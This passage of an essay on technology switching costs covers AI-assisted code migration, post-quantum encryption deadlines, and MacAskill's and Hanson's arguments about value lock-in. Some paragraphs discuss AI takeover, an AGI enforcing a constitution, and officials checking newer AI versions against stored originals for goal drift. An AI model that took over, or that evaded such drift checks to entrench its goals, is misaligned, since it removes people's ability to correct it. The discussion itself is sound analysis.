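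If writing the new code is half the cost of a conversion, and reviewing and installing it is the other half, then AI that makes the writing free cuts the total cost only by half. In *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (2025), AI wrote 74 per cent of the submitted changes, and developers estimated that the work took 50 per cent less time. To reduce the cost much further, AI has to make reviewing cheaper too.

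Conversions of old business software are especially hard to check. Many companies still run programs in COBOL, a language from around 1960. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026) explains that tests for these programs often cover only a few real situations. Some old errors have also become part of how the business works, so a faithful conversion has to reproduce them. AI agents may help by inventing cases that nobody thought to test.

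Google's experience suggests a different way to reduce switching costs, which is to automate much of the work. Its programs ran on x86 processors, and it wanted them to run on Arm processors as well. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google has adapted about 30,000 of more than 100,000 software packages. Of the 38,156 recorded changes, about 1 per cent adapted the code itself, and most were small adjustments to settings. Automated tools without AI made 84 per cent of all changes. An AI agent using a 2025 model fixed 30 per cent of a sample of 245 harder problems.

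The adapted programs run on either kind of processor, so Google can keep using its old machines while it buys new ones. Much of the work will not have to be repeated for a third kind. The first conversion took a lot of work partly because it removed assumptions that would have made later conversions difficult too.

### Replacing encryption around the world

Encryption is a harder test, because the same few methods protect equipment belonging to millions of owners. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods that most computers use to set up secure connections. Governments therefore want owners to switch to methods designed to resist quantum attacks, including the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

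AI has made the move to post-quantum cryptography more urgent. Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reports that AI developers had privately told the US National Security Agency (NSA) about discoveries affecting the cryptography now in use. American, British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies then called for a faster changeover. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that the American agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cyber-security agency, the NCSC, also urged prompt action, though its chief executive advised most users to take a measured approach.

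Otto also reports that an executive order earlier in 2026 moved the American government's deadline from 2035 to 2030, cutting the time left from about nine years to four. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) gives the deadline as 2031. From January 2027, new equipment for American national security systems must use the resistant methods. Google has set itself a deadline of 2029.

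Users do not all have to switch at once. When two computers connect, they can choose a method that both support. This negotiation works as a converter, so a server can add a new method without cutting off older machines. But the NSA's advice also covers equipment that owners cannot update, which they will have to isolate or replace. And better encryption cannot protect messages that an attacker has already copied and is storing until a quantum computer is available to decrypt them.

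The replacements may also need to be replaced. In the same week as the NSA's advice, Anthropic published results that weaken the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The company does not consider this a practical break, but it is somewhat less confident in the standards for the long run. Security specialists therefore recommend *crypto-agility*, which means knowing where a system uses encryption and being able to change the method without rebuilding the rest of it.

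Spain's railway sleepers have fittings for two gauges, so they allow for only one change. Crypto-agility is more general, because owners can prepare for a new method without knowing which one it will be. It is still unclear whether this works at scale, since the main deadlines are years away. Governments and a few large suppliers are also pushing the change hard, so even if it succeeds, we will not learn much about standards that nobody is in charge of replacing.

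### When equipment grows as fast as wealth

Richer people can afford to replace more, but they may also have more to replace. The burden of a conversion is roughly

(cost of converting one unit × number of units) ÷ income.

Suppose that converting everything would cost 2 per cent of a year's income today, and that income then grows tenfold.

| Growth of the installed base | Cost of converting one unit | Burden, as a share of a year's income |
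|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Unchanged | 0.6% |
| 10 times | Unchanged | 2% |
| 30 times | Unchanged | 6% |
| 30 times | One-tenth | 0.6% |

If the installed base grows as fast as income, the cost of switching stays the same relative to income. If it grows faster, as it does in a network's early years, switching becomes harder to afford even as people get richer. The cost of unifying Australia's rail gauges rose by more than 11 per cent a year for sixty years. Cheaper conversion can offset the growth of the installed base, which is why the results from Bun and Bloomberg matter.

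Being able to afford a conversion also doesn't make it worthwhile. A keyboard that saves a typist less time than it takes to learn is a bad investment for a rich typist as well as a poor one. Wealth helps most with things, such as clean air, that people will spend a larger share of their income on as they get richer. It could also help if later generations come to think a technology is morally wrong and will pay to stop using it, whatever the financial return.

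### Values and power

During a fast transition, people may commit to things that last longer than equipment. In his Forethought essay on persistent path dependence, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that events this century could settle who holds power, and what values they hold, for as long as civilisation lasts. He estimates that about a third of the uncertainty about the long-run value of the future will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

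MacAskill argues that constant change in the past does not mean constant change in the future, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. He is answering the objection that the effects of present actions will "wash out" over long periods because empires fall and beliefs change, so only extinction could have permanent effects. People have failed to control the distant future because they die, cannot choose their successors' values, and face unexpected inventions and rivals. Advanced technology might remove all of these obstacles.

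One way later generations could lose options is through institutions that AI enforces. A dominant government could train an AGI to uphold a particular constitution and put it in charge of the police and armed forces. It could also store copies of the original system in several places. As later versions learned and changed, officials could restart a copy of the original to check whether the newer versions' goals had drifted. If rulers could also live indefinitely, or design successors who shared their values, generational turnover would no longer bring change.

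New inventions would stop upsetting such an arrangement once a society had discovered nearly everything it could, a point MacAskill calls *technological maturity*. Rapid invention therefore can't keep reopening old choices forever. Faster research might also bring maturity sooner, and whatever is in place then may face no new competitors.

Space settlement could also end competition between groups. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles them first could keep them. MacAskill thinks the Sun's energy output over minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, so the first settlers could claim a great deal quickly. The initial division of space would then matter for as long as settlers could defend their claims.

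MacAskill suggests that a government could turn temporary control into permanent control by securing its power for ten years, using those years to secure the next twenty, then using those to secure the next forty, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Suppose, as an invented example, that the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first period. If the risk stays at 10 per cent in each new period, its chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, is 35 per cent and continues to fall towards zero. If the risk halves each period, the chance is 81 per cent and hardly falls after that. The risk per year falls in both cases, because each period is twice as long as the last, but control can become permanent only if the risk per period also falls.

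These mechanisms mostly fix values and power, and would be compatible with almost any railway gauge or programming language.

### Hanson's objections

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson had criticised an earlier version of these ideas from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He points out that things that can last indefinitely still change. Cities, firms and nations outlive their members, but their values shift. Software can last forever, but it changes and gradually stops working well. Sheer longevity also doesn't give a group control of the world, since many long-lived groups could go on competing.

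Hanson thinks one group could take over only if some AI improved so suddenly that it left everyone else behind, which he considers unlikely. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would probably meet competing aliens in about a billion years.

The 2025 essay partly answers the first of these points. Firms change because people join and leave them, but officials could compare an AI with a stored copy of the original. This would reveal a change in goals only if they knew how to read those goals and had got them right to begin with. They would also have to decide how an old constitution applied to situations its authors had never imagined. The essay's argument about defending star systems answers the second point better, because it holds even when there are several powers and does not require a takeover. The point about aliens makes little difference for most purposes, because lock-in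 could still last a billion years.

Hanson's strongest objection is to the *long reflection* that MacAskill proposes in his book, a stable period in which people work out what they value before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill accepts that society might have to limit competition to make this possible. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to do this could lock in its own values instead. He also doubts that expert deliberation has caused much moral change in the past. MacAskill recognises that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in, but a powerful regulator would still be a risk.

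MacAskill's mechanisms do not fully answer one version of the "wash out" objection, which is that an effect may last for a very long time without anyone being able to say in advance whether it is good or bad. Rulers who never die, for example, might repeat their mistakes forever or eventually learn from them. MacAskill has a reasonable reply for people who worry mainly about an AI takeover. An AI that took over would probably build its own civilisation, so anyone trying to prevent this already believes that they can predict which of two lasting civilisations would be worse. But that belief may be easier to defend about an AI takeover than about a choice between two human governments.

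### When a technical choice could fix power

Choosing a technology could have effects of this kind if it decided who can enforce rules and if nobody else could build a rival in time. A keyboard layout meets neither condition, but a computer chip might meet both for a while. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan make essential parts of the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that this would give them bargaining power early in an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. If a different chip design let one country make everything at home, it would also shift power between countries.

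The choice of an AI system for police and military robots is a clearer case. The barriers in Arthur's model are fixed, but a government whose robots all obeyed one system could use those robots to stop anyone from developing another, which would push the barrier for its rivals further away. Jedlička also expects early decisions about AI systems' training data and instructions to leave traces in their successors. If so, a choice that looked technical could pass on the values of whoever made it. But developers can retrain a model, so the traces would last only if developers didn't notice them or didn't want to remove them.

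People who are still deciding what they want have to choose how to hold their flexible influence. In this invented example, general-purpose equipment grows in value by 20 per cent a year and specialised equipment by 25 per cent. Specialised equipment loses 30 per cent of its value when it is converted to a new purpose, or 15 per cent with help from AI. The table shows how the value of a stock initially worth 1 changes.

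| Years of reflection | Stay general | Specialise, then lose 30% | Specialise, then lose 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 7.9 |

If people lose 30 per cent in conversion, they do better to stay general unless they need more than about nine years to settle their goals. If they lose 15 per cent, that threshold falls to about four years. An AI with settled goals could specialise from the start and have 9.3 after ten years. People would have 30 per cent less in the first case and 15 per cent less in the second. A smaller conversion loss therefore narrows the gap that worries readers of Christiano's argument, but doesn't remove it.

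These figures assume that people can buy what they want once they have decided. If others already own the star systems and will not sell, or if an AI enforces a constitution that forbids the change, more money will not help. Part of the influence would then have to be votes, treaty rights or a share in control of the AI.

### What would it cost to keep options open?

Forethought proposes making some new laws and institutions explicitly temporary, so that they lapse unless people renew them. The United States and its partners did this with Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites. They began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The knowledge that the first terms were temporary helped persuade other countries to join. MacAskill suggests that if AI speeds up development, a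 law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years, which would keep the deadline in step with the pace of change.

An expiry date may deter investors from building something that needs stable rules, and it ends useful protections along with harmful ones. It also removes only the legal commitment. If everyone has built equipment around a temporary rule, they may renew it because abandoning it has become too expensive. And a ruler who controls the police can ignore the date. Temporary terms therefore seem most useful for questions such as the rights of AI systems or the ownership of space, if countries set them before anyone has built much or gained too much power.

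Another proposal is to slow the intelligence explosion itself. Countries could agree to limit how many chips or power stations they build each year, which in Arthur's model would be like going from 100 buyers a year back towards 10. Inspectors can see power stations, but improvements in software are much harder to restrict. Each country would also be tempted to continue while the others stopped.

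Forethought sees some reasons to hope that countries could agree to slow down and keep to the agreement. Political leaders have a lot to lose from an economy that doubles every six months, and a country would find it difficult to hide a sudden acceleration from its rivals' spies. Since countries would face the same choice repeatedly, each could respond to a breach by speeding up too. But the delay would harm people who would have benefited from faster medical research, for instance. Some versions of the plan also rely on one country or project having a large lead, which increases the danger of a single power controlling everyone else. Forethought prefers versions that divide control among several companies or democratic countries, though a larger group may find it harder to agree on when to stop.

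Countries could also delay claims on space, perhaps through a rule that takes effect only when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the Earth's. They would give up little now because hardly anyone is using these resources, but that is also why governments have not taken the subject seriously. An early treaty might also turn out worse than one written later by better-informed people, so an expiry date would be sensible here as well.

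Collingridge preferred to make technologies easier to correct, since he doubted that people would get much better at predicting their effects. Crypto-agility and Google's work on two kinds of processor follow this approach. A company can start on its own, without a world authority or a general slowdown, but it has to pay for the extra design and testing before it knows whether it will ever need to switch. A government could require this from suppliers of the systems it buys, much as the United States now does with quantum-resistant encryption.
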